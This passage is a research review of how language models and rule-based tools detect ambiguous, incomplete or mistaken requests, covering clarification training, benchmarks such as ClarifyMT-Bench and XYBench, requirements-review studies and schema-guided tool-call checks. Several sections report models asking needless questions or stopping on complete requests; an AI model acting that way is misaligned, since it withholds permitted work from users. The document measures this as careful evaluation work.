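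The trained model needs one call per turn. At 50 queries a second, running it costs about $3,200 a month, compared with $26,200 for the cheapest commercial model in the comparison. In a live trial against the company's previous classifier, it reduced misrouting by 8%, and customers' problems took 19% less time to resolve even though each step was slower. But the training examples covered only messages that fit more than one purpose on the company's list. Nandi and colleagues exclude other gaps, such as the unclear "them" in "Book a restaurant for them". A developer who trains a model this way puts much of the schema inside the model, where it is harder to inspect.

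Training can reward good questions instead of supplying examples. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone made models ask about every query or ask questions too vague to recover the missing fact. Their training uses two rewards. One depends on whether the query was really ambiguous, and teaches the model when to ask. The other teaches it how to ask, by measuring how much the person's reply helps a separate, unchanging model predict the correct answer:

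reward = log P(answer | request, reply) − log P(answer | request)

For example, a question scores log 4 if the reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, and zero if the reply leaves that probability unchanged, even if the question sounded sensible.

A detector can also be trained without changing the model. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained *probes*, small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to recognise questions that lacked information. This needs access to the model's internals but no extra model calls. Probes trained on single questions couldn't tell when a conversation had supplied enough information to answer. Training on conversations fixed this, but the resulting probes did no better than a classifier based only on which words appeared. A gate that used the probe to decide when to answer came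 close to one given the true labels, but did not reliably beat letting the models answer normally. Most of the remaining loss came from how the models used the clarification, which a better detector wouldn't fix.

| Method | What the model produces | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection | A list of unclear points | 1 |
| Answer sampling | Ten answers to compare | 10, plus grouping |
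| Intent-Sim | One question and ten simulated replies | 11, plus grouping |
| Listing the readings | Possible meanings, merged and weighted | 1 to 3 |
| Trained model | A question or an answer | 1 per turn, after training |
| Probe | Nothing extra | 0, after training |

### What introspection and sampling each catch

Liu and Erdelt compared introspection with sampling on 300 tasks in which the model turns a person's request for information into a query in SQL, a database language. Annotators had marked 1,550 gaps in these tasks. Some were in the wording, such as a term that could refer to two columns. Others were technical choices that the request did not mention, such as what to do with missing values.

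For introspection, the model read the request and the database description and wrote its questions in one call. For sampling, it wrote ten different SQL queries in one call, then compared them and wrote questions about the differences in a second call. The researchers report the detection rate for each method and for the two together, so the overlap can be calculated.

| Share of the 1,550 gaps | GLM | MiniMax | Qwen | Gemini |
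|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods caught it | 51.2% | 56.4% | 43.9% | 42.4% |
| Introspection only | 10.3% | 6.4% | 13.5% | 14.2% |
| Sampling only | 8.6% | 9.6% | 8.7% | 4.8% |
| Neither | 29.9% | 27.6% | 33.9% | 38.6% |

Introspection and sampling caught mostly the same gaps, but each did better on a different kind. With GLM-4.5-Air, introspection caught 87% of the terms that could refer to several parts of the database, and sampling caught 70%. When the gap was whether to keep records that have no match in another table, sampling caught 51% and introspection 30%. With MiniMax-M2.5, sampling caught 86% of those gaps and introspection 38%. A request doesn't mention unmatched records, but anyone who writes the query has to include or drop them, so comparing ten queries can reveal that the request left this choice open.

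The pattern had exceptions. Introspection did better on sort direction, even though that is also a technical choice. Both methods nearly always missed when a request didn't specify the number of decimal places. The sampled queries differed in their rounding in 44% of the tasks with this gap, but the model that compared them seldom wrote a question about it, perhaps because it treated rounding as cosmetic.

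The "neither" row overstates how often both methods missed a gap. In 265 cases, the gap was a definition that the researchers had hidden from the model, and the scoring program could credit each question with only one gap. When Liu and Erdelt allowed it to credit more, the share of these gaps that the three open models detected with a single method rose from 20–30% to 72–86%. The study doesn't report a false-stop rate, and a model told to list every ambiguity will list something for almost any request. Even after duplicates were merged, the two methods together produced about ten questions per task.

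Few people would answer ten questions to get one table, so Liu and Erdelt also tested an agent that could ask only a few. With no list of suggested questions, the agent using GLM-4.5-Air scored 13.0 out of 100. It scored 20.4 with questions from introspection and 20.2 with questions from both introspection and sampling. The extra gaps that sampling found didn't raise the score because they were technical choices that the benchmark treats as non-critical, and the agent had too few questions to ask about many of them. The other two models in this test gained less than a point from adding sampling.

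Liu and Erdelt expect the same division in other work where a model must produce something definite, such as code or a tool call, but they haven't tested this. For the shared drive, a harness could have the model draft ten sets of deletion commands. Some might follow shortcuts into other teams' folders while others skip them. That difference would show a need to ask whether to follow the shortcuts, which nothing in the request "clean up the old files" would prompt.

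### Answering too early and asking too long

A check for missing information must also determine when there is enough to answer. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with six kinds of simulated user, producing 6,120 conversations of two or three turns. At each turn, ten models produced either a clarifying question or an answer.

Every opening request was ambiguous, so the right response was to ask a clarifying question. The simulated user then gave a precise reply, refused to say more, or gave a poor reply that was vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. The model was supposed to answer after a precise reply or a refusal, and to ask again after a poor reply. The error rates below are calculated from the published accuracy figures. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't cover newer ones.

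| | Answered the opening request | Answered after a poor reply | Asked again after a precise reply | Asked again after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 19% | 31% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11% | 7% | 51% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25% | 6% | 63% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13% | 56% | 3% | 27% |
| Average of all ten | 23% | 22% | 34% | 56% |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. The models they tested did so in more than a fifth of the cases where they should have asked a question, but they asked needless questions even more often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom accepted a poor reply, but it also questioned most people who had given it what it needed. These models asked far more questions than those in Su and Cardie's experiment, probably because Luo and colleagues' test made them choose between asking and answering, which is itself a form of introspection.

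The paper also reports that average accuracy falls during a conversation, from 77% in the first turn to 54% in the second and 49% in the third. This probably exaggerates the decline, because the table seems to count a second turn as correct only if the first was correct too. For all ten models, the second-turn figure is within a percentage point of the first-turn accuracy multiplied by the separately reported accuracy for second-turn decisions. Under this scoring, a model that was right 75% of the time at every turn would get about 56% in the second.

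More elaborate methods gave mixed results on this test. Intent-Sim lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on second-turn decisions from 71.2% to 61.6%. A system built by Luo and colleagues raised accuracy to 88.4%, using five model calls per turn. The system predicts the type of user and records which slots are filled, empty or in conflict, much like a form's state, except that the model defines the slots.

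### What no form lists

An ordinary form can miss conflicts like those in that record. It can accept a valid departure date even though the traveller's calendar shows a meeting in Manchester that afternoon. A developer could write a rule for calendars, but not for every document that might contradict a request. A model can compare the request with whatever material it is given. It may also flag a request that is merely odd, such as a day trip from Manchester to Boston, which would leave the traveller almost no time in Boston.

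ClarifyMT-Bench gives some evidence on how models handle contradictions. GPT-4.1 asked again after 82% of the contradictory replies and 31% of the precise ones, so it was responding to the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after 92% and 63%, so it caught more contradictions but was much worse at telling the two kinds of reply apart.

A request can also be complete and consistent but mistaken. Suppose the person wants the old files cleared because the drive is full, but last week's video recordings take up most of the space. Even if every slot held a correct value, deleting the old files would leave the drive full. Programmers call this an *XY problem*, in which someone wants X, assumes that Y will achieve it, and asks only about Y. *XYBench*, a summary by the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of someone who asks how to thicken frosting that keeps sliding off their cupcakes,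 when the cupcakes are still too warm to frost.

Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *XYBench*, collected 8,115 such questions. They took 1,741 from Stack Overflow and related forums, wrote up 102 from other discussions and their own experience, and generated the rest from how-to articles. They gave the questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-9B, and another model judged the responses. On the Stack Overflow questions, the results were:

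| Share of answers that | Five models | Human answers |
|---|---|---|
| offer a solution to the stated request | 75–86% | 58–66% |
| offer a solution to the underlying goal | 59–71% | 67% |
| focus on the underlying goal | 35–41% | 52–55% |
| steer the person away from the mistaken approach | 47–60% | 79–81% |

The models often mentioned the better solution, and GPT-5 did so slightly more often than the people. But the models tended to put it after a full answer to the literal question, where someone in a hurry may not read it. An agent that acts instead of writing advice may delete the old files without ever mentioning the better solution.

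As with ambiguity, the models did better when the test presented the choice explicitly. When offered a literal answer and one that addressed the underlying goal, they chose the second for 71 to 84% of the Stack Overflow questions. When Yerukola and colleagues told the models the person's real goal, the answers focused on it up to twice as often. Even then, only Gemini 3.1 Pro did as well as the human answers, and only on the forum questions. A harness could use this by prompting the model, in a separate call before the agent acts, to state what the person is probably trying to achieve and whether the request would achieve it.

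The human figures somewhat overstate how often people notice the mistake. The researchers found the forum questions by searching for discussions in which someone had mentioned an "XY problem", so at least one person had already noticed the mistake in every case. People answering an ordinary run of questions would presumably miss more. The test also contains no requests where the stated approach was fine, so a model that challenged every plan would score well despite being tiresome to use.

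## Rules and models reviewing written requirements

Requirements documents, unlike the questions in XYBench, contain both sound and faulty statements, so a test based on them can also measure how often a tool wrongly flags a sound one. Experts can mark each statement as sound or faulty, and researchers can then score rule-based tools and language models against the same marks.

### Word lists against ChatGPT

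*Rule-based NLP vs ChatGPT in Ambiguity Detection, a Preliminary Study* (Fantechi, Gnesi and Semini, 2023) is an early comparison of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3, with QuARS, a tool from the researchers' own laboratory that looks for risky words and sentence patterns. The researchers gave both tools four requirements documents and asked ChatGPT only to find the ambiguities. ChatGPT's answers varied between attempts, so they repeated the longer tests on different days.

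| Document | Ambiguities | QuARS found | QuARS precision | ChatGPT found, run by run | ChatGPT precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 9 | 8 | 89% | 7, 3 | 100%, 60% |
| Smart home | 22 | 17 | 24% | 3, 2 | 21%, 17% |
| Library | 22 | 12 | 46% | 2, 1, 4, 9, 10 | 41% to 75% |

QuARS found more in every row, but the totals don't show that the two tools could find different kinds of problems. The fourth document, for a coffee machine, says "The British market requires tea and excludes any ring tone." QuARS flagged the word "any", which was harmless. ChatGPT pointed out that the sentence leaves open whether the machine should adjust itself for Britain or whether someone has to set it. A search for particular words would not find that gap. The researchers agreed that the gap was real but classed it as incompleteness, which their test didn't score. In the online shop document, ChatGPT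 also found an ambiguity that the researchers had never noticed, although they had been using the document for some time.

Pereira, Costa and Parreira Júnior (2026), in *Extending the Comparative Study of Anomaly Detection Tools in Software Requirements*, ran a larger test on 265 requirements from three public documents. This time they gave ChatGPT a description of each of the six kinds of fault to look for. ChatGPT found 27 of the 96 faults and raised 27 false flags. Tactile Check, a Microsoft Word add-on that uses fixed patterns and word lists, found 63 and raised 49 false flags. Tactile Check found 16 of the 23 loopholes, such as "if possible", and raised 20 false flags for this kind of fault. ChatGPT found one loophole and raised two false flags.

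The quality of the rules mattered too. A second rule-based tool, RETA, had almost the same detection rate as Tactile Check, but it raised 318 false alarms while finding 53 faults, partly because it flagged words such as "support" and "use" wherever they appeared. More exact rules would help, although *Context-Adaptive Requirements Defect Prediction through Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) notes that hand-written rules for vague pronouns and subjective language are difficult to maintain.

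Both comparisons give word lists an advantage, because many of the faults they count are defined by particular words. Pereira and colleagues also judged one sentence at a time, so their test does not cover anything missing from the document as a whole.

The marks are also uncertain. Both teams used a document about a smart home system called DigitalHome. Fantechi and colleagues counted 22 ambiguities in it, while Pereira and colleagues, who used a different list of faults and divided the text differently, found faults in only 10 requirements. *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) also used DigitalHome, with Llama 2 as its model. Llama 2 caught most of the flawed requirements but also flagged many sound ones, which is the opposite of ChatGPT's pattern of errors.

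### Nine criteria and a hundred runs

*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of models. The test used 13 requirements for a small robotic manipulator on the International Space Station, taken from a NASA-sponsored design competition. Three of the researchers, two with decades of experience, judged every requirement separately and then agreed on final labels.

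The labels cover nine criteria. Seven come from the handbook of the International Council on Systems Engineering: a requirement should be necessary, appropriate in its level of detail, unambiguous, complete, singular (about one thing only), correct, and conforming to a standard style. The other two are "no issues" and "unsure of category". The experts made 117 judgements in total and recorded a problem in 30 of them (about 26%).

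Ten models each made the same 117 judgements 100 times. The prompt described the project and explained all nine criteria, so the models didn't have to work out what might be wrong with a requirement. Because the prompt gave them a checklist, the results can't show what the models would find without one.

| Model | Released | Median detection rate | Lowest and highest run | Median false-flag rate |
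|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0% | 0–7% | 15% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47% | 20–63% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 3% | 3–3% | about 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13% | 7–20% | about 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 10% | 7–17% | about 16% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 27% | 13–67% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 27% | 17–43% | 20% |
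| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 40% | 17–57% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 33% | 13–50% | 11% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 30% | 13–63% | 25% |

The false-flag rate is the share of sound judgements that the model marked as problems. The three approximate figures follow from the models' published accuracy. The paper's abstract gives 47% detection and 11% false flags for the best Anthropic model, but in the detailed results the 47% is GPT-5's detection rate and the 11% is Claude Opus 4.7's false-flag rate.

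Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 74% of the judgements. A program that never flagged anything would have scored the same. GPT-5 found nearly half the problems but scored 68%, lower than that program would have.

The false-flag rates are also slightly too low, because 26 of the 87 judgements without a problem belong to "no issues" and "unsure of category", which Claude Opus 4.7 seldom or never used. On the seven real criteria, its false-flag rate was about 15%.

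Human reviewers also miss many faults. In Porter and Votta's experiment, teams of three professional developers found between 15% and 43% of the known faults, a range that includes the models' 33% detection rate. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different documents and counted faults differently. Shefa and colleagues did not test a rule-based tool or a fresh group of human reviewers on the 13 requirements. A score for either would have made the models' results much easier to judge.

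The models did better on a second set of 20 requirements, which student engineers had written in 20 minutes for a device that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. GPT-5's detection rate rose to 61% and its false-flag rate fell to 3%. Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate rose only from 33% to 35%. Shefa and colleagues think the models did better because the faults were more obvious, and consider the NASA set a better guide to engineering practice. Requests to an assistant may be more like the students' requirements, since people write them quickly and without training. But the published rates imply that there was a problem to find in nearly 60% of the judgements in the second set, and few everyday requests would have problems that often.

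### What Claude Opus 4.7 missed

The results for each criterion are based on very few cases. In the table below, the number of problems is derived from the published rates, and the other columns are medians for Claude Opus 4.7.

| Criterion | Requirements with the problem | Problems missed | Sound requirements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming | 10 of 13 | 50% | 67% |
| Correct | 9 of 13 | 89% | 0% |
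| Unambiguous | 4 of 13 | 50% | 33% |
| Complete | 2 of 13 | 50% | 9% |
| Singular | 2 of 13 | 50% | 18% |
| Appropriate | 2 of 13 | 50% | 0% |
| Necessary | 1 of 13 | 100% | 17% |

For completeness, the criterion closest to missing information, the share of problems missed ranged from 0% to 100% between runs. Only two requirements were incomplete, so each one missed changed the share by 50 percentage points. The model missed the only unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs, but a single example is little evidence of how it handles unnecessary requirements in general.

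The evidence about correctness is better. Nine requirements didn't accurately represent the need behind them, and in a typical run the model caught one of them. To catch the others, it would have had to compare each requirement with the project description, whereas vague wording is often visible in the sentence itself. An assistant faces the same difficulty when a request is clear but conflicts with something in the person's files.

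The test probably underestimates what a careful developer could achieve. Shefa and colleagues used one plain prompt without examples, and the newest models dated from April 2026. The criteria were also very general. For instance, "complete" meant that a requirement "sufficiently describes" what is necessary, with no guidance on how to judge this. In Porter and Votta's experiment, similarly general questions hadn't helped human readers either.

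### Turning the criteria into rules

In *MARQ*, the same team (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) then replaced the general criteria with more specific ones by writing a set of rules for each criterion. The rules combine the reasoning that experts had used while judging requirements with guidance from engineering handbooks. The model receives these rules as a checklist under the criterion's definition, and a requirement that breaks any applicable rule fails the criterion. MARQ keeps the rules separate from the model, so an organisation can change models without rewriting the rules.

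The researchers returned to the 13 NASA requirements and ran three models 100 times with the rules and 100 times without them, keeping everything else the same. Gemma 3 12B is a small model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| | Detection without rules | Detection with rules | False flags without rules | False flags with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% | 83% | 26% | 11% |
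| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65% | 90% | 34% | 41% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17% | 57% | 32% | 20% |

Even without the rules, the two larger models had higher median detection rates than any of the ten earlier models. Their false-flag rates were high too: Claude Opus 5 matched the highest of the earlier models, at 26%, and GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded it. (The false-flag rates aren't exactly comparable, because MARQ drops the "unsure of category" column.)

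Adding the rules raised overall detection for all three models. Claude Opus 5's worst run with the rules found more problems than its best run without them. GPT-5.6 Sol found more problems but also flagged more requirements that were sound, and even with the rules, fewer than half of its flags were correct.

Most of this improvement came from correctness and conformance, which account for 19 of the 30 problems. The results for completeness and ambiguity are very different. The table shows these results as counts for a typical run, first without the rules and then with them.

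| | Incomplete requirements found (of 2) | Complete requirements flagged (of 11) | Ambiguous requirements found (of 4) | Clear requirements flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2, then 1 | 8, then 1 | 3, then 3 | 4, then 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2, then 2 | 11, then 11 | 4, then 4 | 8, then 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 1 | 2, then 6 |

On the two criteria that matter most for underspecified requests, the rules didn't raise typical detection for any of the models. There were only two incomplete requirements and four ambiguous ones, far too few to show that rules make detection worse. But given this result, MARQ's headline figures aren't evidence that rules help a model notice gaps.

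The rules could still make a model more useful by reducing needless questions. Without them, Claude Opus 5 flagged 10 requirements as incomplete, and two of those flags were correct. With them, it flagged two and missed one gap. If every flag led to one question, and all questions were equally burdensome, the version with rules would be better unless missing a gap was worse than asking eight extra questions. The rules may have led the model to treat fewer details as necessary for a complete requirement, which would explain both the missed gap and the drop in false flags.

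The comparison as a whole also has a problem, because the rules and the labels come from the same panel of experts. The rules don't mention the robot or any particular requirement, but they describe how these experts interpret the criteria, and the test measures agreement with the same experts. That might suit an organisation that wants a model to apply its own reviewers' standards. It is still unknown whether the rules would help with another panel's labels or a different set of requirements.

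### Students working with ChatGPT

Both papers recommend using models to help human reviewers, who would make the final decision. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this with 34 computer engineering students. Each student inspected requirements for two video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without, and looked for nine kinds of fault that a reference sheet defined with examples. Each document had about 40 requirements, roughly half of them faulty.

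With ChatGPT, the students scored about 8% lower on a measure that combines precision and recall, and they didn't finish any sooner. Broccia and colleagues interpret this as a negative effect and suggest that some students relied on ChatGPT too much. The evidence for harm is weak, though, because the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap. The study also had only two groups, one that started with ChatGPT and one that started without it, so it can't cleanly separate ChatGPT's effect from a difference in how quickly the groups learned.

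The experiment gives reason to doubt that adding a model automatically helps a person with a checklist. The students used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o found almost nothing in the NASA test. A better model might have helped, but someone would still have had to separate its real findings from its false alarms.

### Repeatable results and detected gaps

A rule-based tool always gives the same flags for the same text, so if an author rewrites one requirement and runs the tool again, any change in the flags comes from the rewriting. Fixes to the tool also last. One of ChatGPT's findings in the smart home document showed that QuARS's dictionary lacked the word "compatible". Once a developer adds the word, QuARS will flag it in every later document that contains it, whereas adding it to a model's prompt only makes a flag more likely.

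Models are much less consistent. GPT-5 found 20% of the problems in its worst run and 63% in its best, with the same prompt and the same requirements. Someone who runs the check once can't tell whether it was a good run or a bad one. Shefa and colleagues found that lowering the temperature hardly helped. With GPT-5.4 at a temperature of zero, the detection rate still ranged from 20% to 50%.

GPT-5.4's median also varied between batches, from 40% in the main experiment to 37% in a second batch of 100 runs at the same temperature, so a gap of two or three points between models in the earlier table may be due to chance.

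A check can be repeatable and still be useless. Claude Opus 4.1 was the most consistent of the ten models, but its detection rate was 3% in every run. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as consistent about completeness in the MARQ test, where it marked almost every requirement as incomplete in every run. It usually caught both of the real gaps, but a program that flagged every requirement would also catch them.

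Rules can be consistently wrong too. Before the repair, QuARS would have missed "compatible" in every document, no matter how many times it was run. A language model that misses a gap in one run may find it in the next, so combining several runs can help. The five ChatGPT runs on the library document each found between 1 and 10 of the 22 ambiguities, and together they found 12, the same number as QuARS.

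Combining runs has limits because a model tends to miss the same things each time. The five ChatGPT runs together found only 55% of the ambiguities, but they should have found almost 80% if their mistakes had been independent. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to flag the unnecessary requirement in 100 attempts, and another attempt would probably have failed too. False flags also accumulate across runs, and the five ChatGPT runs produced 27, counting repeats, compared with 14 from QuARS.

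Written rules can make a model more consistent, though not always. In the MARQ test, GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate ranged from 37% to 83% without them and from 80% to 93% with them. Gemma's still ranged from 20% to 100%, almost as widely as before. Shefa and colleagues suggest using only rule-based tools for some criteria, such as whether a requirement is about one thing only, since the sentence structure mostly shows the answer. Completeness is harder for these tools to check, because they can detect whether a requirement has a condition but not whether it has the right one.

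## Checking tool calls with and without a schema

A tool's schema lists every *parameter* (a slot that the call fills) that the tool needs, whereas nobody can list in advance everything a requirement should contain. A form should therefore have its best chance of doing better than a model's judgement when checking tool calls.

### Complete calls from incomplete requests

Code can compare a finished tool call with its schema using almost no compute. The validator in *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) checks that the tool exists, that the call contains every required parameter and no unknown ones, and that each value has the right type. If a model omits a required departure airport, the validator rejects the call.

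If the model invents "New York" as the departure airport for a traveller who lives in Manchester, the call still passes the schema check because the value is text, as the schema requires.

In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked ten volunteers to write 1,000 requests for 100 real tools, then sorted the faulty ones by what was wrong with them. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked information that the tool needed, 17% contained a mistake such as a wrong password, 15% asked for something the tool couldn't do, and 11% could refer to more than one thing. A check for empty slots addresses only the 56% with missing information, because a wrong password, for example, still fills its slot.

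The researchers then gave models requests with information removed. GPT-4o asked the expected question in 52% of cases, and in 90% when an added prompt told it to compare the request with the tool's requirements before making any call. With the same prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini went from 0% to 78%. GPT-4o's calls improved much less, from 48% correct to 58%, so asking the right question didn't guarantee a correct call. The main test contained no complete requests, so it can't provide a false-stop rate, but GPT-4o with the prompt asked an average of 0.62 irrelevant or repeated questions per task.

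In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) mixed complete requests with incomplete ones. They created the incomplete requests by picking one required parameter and having a model rewrite the request without it. The model under test could call the tool, ask a question, say that it couldn't help, or answer directly, but answering directly was always wrong. GPT-4o made the right choice in 61.3% of 300 cases. Training a small model on similar examples raised its score from 47.8% to 67.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7% because it had become too cautious. A training method that also included examples of wrong responses reduced that loss by about a third.

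### Making the model list what it needs

In *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more detailed prompt helps. They took tasks from APIBank, which has conversations about 73 tools, and ToolBench, which uses real web services. In 900 cases they replaced the tool the request needed with a similar but unsuitable one. In another 710, GPT-4 removed necessary information from the user's words. Two of the researchers checked all 1,610 altered cases.

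Models then had to say whether they could make the call, both for these cases and for the complete originals. Nine people with a relevant academic background answered the same question about 180 APIBank cases and were right 81% of the time. GPT-4o did at least as well on APIBank, the easier collection, where it was right 88% of the time on the cases about missing user information.

The researchers' prompt, *Structured Verification*, has the model write its own checklist from the schema and work through it before answering yes or no. The model states the person's goal, lists the data and functions needed to reach it, matches these to the available tools, and checks whether the person has supplied each detail.

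In one example, a business owner wants a VAT number validated and a country's tax rates looked up, but the researchers removed the number and the country from the request. When GPT-4o mini reasoned freely, it noted that a tool existed for each job and answered yes. When it followed the structured steps, it listed the number and the country code as required inputs, found neither in the request, and answered no.

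Yang and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. On the ToolBench cases with a tool removed, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, scored 14.6 with a plain question, 51.0 with free reasoning and 62.2 with the steps. On the cases with user information removed, it scored 0.5, 29.0 and 68.9, respectively.

These gains are less impressive than they look, because a program that rejects every request has an F1 of 66.7 when half the requests are incomplete. Phi-3-small ended up slightly below that score on one test and slightly above it on the other. Accuracy is a better measure, and it rose from 55% to 64% with a tool removed and from 50% to 71% with user information removed.

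Accuracy and F1 together are enough to estimate the detection rate and the false-stop rate. The estimates below are for ToolBench cases with user information removed. They assume equal numbers of complete and incomplete requests, which is approximately true, and could be off by about five points.

| Detection rate, then false-stop rate | Plain question | Free reasoning | Structured steps |
|---|---|---|---|
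| Phi-3-small | 0%, 0% | 20%, 16% | 65%, 24% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23%, 8% | 76%, 58% | 91%, 40% |
| GPT-4o | 62%, 13% | 87%, 43% | 93%, 38% |

For both GPT models, the structured steps did better than free reasoning on both rates. They also caught more gaps than the plain question did, but by stopping far more often. For GPT-4o, the steps would catch about 31 more gaps in every 100 incomplete requests and wrongly stop on about 25 more of every 100 complete ones. If half of all requests are incomplete and every answer fills the gap, the steps are worth using when a missed gap does about twice as much harm as asking a question. If only a tenth are incomplete, a missed gap has to do more than eight times as much harm.

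When a tool was removed, the steps barely improved GPT-4o's F1, which rose from 75.1 to 75.9. Its accuracy fell from 76.5% to 71.1% because its false-stop rate rose from roughly 18% to 49%.

### How SAGE-Agent chooses a question

In Structured Verification, the model makes every decision. SAGE-Agent, which Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2025) describe in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, uses a calculation over the schema for some of them. It works like the ordinary form loop, except that the calculation determines which question comes next and when to stop asking.

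1. The model reads the request and writes candidate calls, putting "unknown" wherever it lacks a value.
2. Code gives each parameter a certainty. This is 1 if the parameter has a value, 1/*n* if it is unknown and the schema allows *n* values, and 0.0001 if it is unknown and the possibilities are endless, as with free text. The certainty of a call is the product of these numbers.
3. If the best call's certainty passes a threshold, the agent makes the call.
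4. Otherwise, the model writes several questions and labels each with the parameters it would settle. Code calculates how much each question would raise the certainty of the best call, on average over the possible replies. It then subtracts 0.5 for each previous question about the same parameter.
5. The agent asks the question with the highest score. If that score is less than a tenth of the current certainty, or the agent has used up its allowance of questions, it makes its best call instead.
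6. The reply narrows the allowed values. "Not business class", for example, removes one of them. The agent then returns to step 2.

Step 4 applies the value-of-information formula to parameters, with the certainty of the best call as the value to be raised.

Suppose a flight tool has two unknown parameters, the cabin and the trip type. The cabin has four allowed values and the trip type has two, so there are eight ways to complete the call, and each has a certainty of 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125.

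| Question | Certainty now | Certainty after the reply | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which cabin? | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| One way or return? | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The agent asks about the cabin, and the traveller says "economy". The question about the trip type is now worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is above the cut-off of 0.05, so the agent asks it. After the reply, the certainty is 1, and the agent books.

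If the traveller had answered the first question with "I'll think about it", the penalty would have lowered the score for asking about the cabin again to 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, so the agent would have asked about the trip type instead. Once it had that answer, the cabin question would score 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, and the agent would ask it again. After another vague reply, the score would be 0.75 − 1 = −0.25. The agent would then stop asking and make its best tool call with the cabin still unsettled, whereas a form with a gate would refuse to book.

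In the example, the agent asks about the cabin first only because the schema allows more cabins than trip types. The calculation counts the options for each parameter but ignores the consequences of a wrong guess. If a file tool had one parameter for whether to delete or archive a file and another with five choices of report format, SAGE-Agent would ask about the report format first. The calculation also treats every option as equally likely, although most people fly economy.

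A more serious weakness is that step 2 counts any value the model writes as certain, wherever it came from. If the model fills in "economy" and "one way" without being told either, the call's certainty is 1 and the agent books at once. The calculation therefore can't detect a gap the model has filled with a guess. It only ranks questions about the gaps the model has marked as unknown.

### Better calls and fewer questions

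Suri and colleagues tested the agent on ClarifyBench, a set of tasks they built around documents, vehicles, share trading, travel and files. A language model played the user and answered the agent's questions. *Coverage* is the share of the expected tool calls that the agent made with the right values. The table shows three of the five agents they compared, all using GPT-4o.

| | Incomplete requests: coverage | Questions per task | Complete requests: coverage | Questions per task |
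|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that can ask questions | 42.9% | 2.68 | 61.2% | 2.15 |
| Same agent, shown the schema's details | 55.7% | 2.56 | 68.1% | 2.10 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 | 71.7% | 1.08 |

On incomplete requests, showing the agent the schema's details raised coverage by 12.8 points and hardly changed the number of questions. SAGE-Agent's calculation added another 4.0 points and cut the number of questions by nearly half. So most of the improvement in the calls came from putting the schema in the model's input. The paper's headline figure of 7–39% higher coverage is for relative increases, not points.

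The drop in questions is a more reliable result than the gain in coverage. Coverage varied widely, with published spreads of more than 20 points. If these spreads are standard deviations across the 213 incomplete tasks, SAGE-Agent's 4.0-point lead in coverage is a little under two standard errors, which chance could explain, while the drop in questions is about six standard errors. The pattern was similar with Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model. SAGE-Agent had 54.6% coverage with 1.41 questions, compared with 51.1% and 2.07 questions for the agent shown the schema.

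On complete requests, SAGE-Agent still asked 1.08 questions per task, when ideally it would have asked none. This is partly because each task contains an average of 2.4 follow-up requests, so the agent asked roughly one question for every three requests. But it asked 78% as many questions when nothing was missing as when something was. It asked fewer questions than its rivals throughout, which doesn't show that it can tell incomplete requests from complete ones. The paper doesn't report a false-stop rate, which would show whether it can.

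### Testing on gaps cut from the schema

All these tests made most of their gaps by removing information that belonged in a tool call. For ClarifyBench, the researchers took calls that had worked, hid up to three of the values, and had GPT-4o write requests that omitted them. Ross and colleagues dropped a required parameter, and Yang and colleagues told GPT-4 to remove information that the tool needed. In each case, a check that goes through the schema covers exactly the places where information was removed.

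These tests don't include omissions that no parameter covers, such as a missing maximum price, so the results probably overstate how well a schema-guided check would find omissions in general.

The four papers also don't show that a form does better than a model, because none includes a baseline in which code alone decides when to ask. A strict version would search the request for each parameter's allowed values, which might work for airport names but would fail on "next Friday". A more realistic version would have the same model fill in the call and mark the unknowns, then have code ask about every required parameter still unknown, in schema order.

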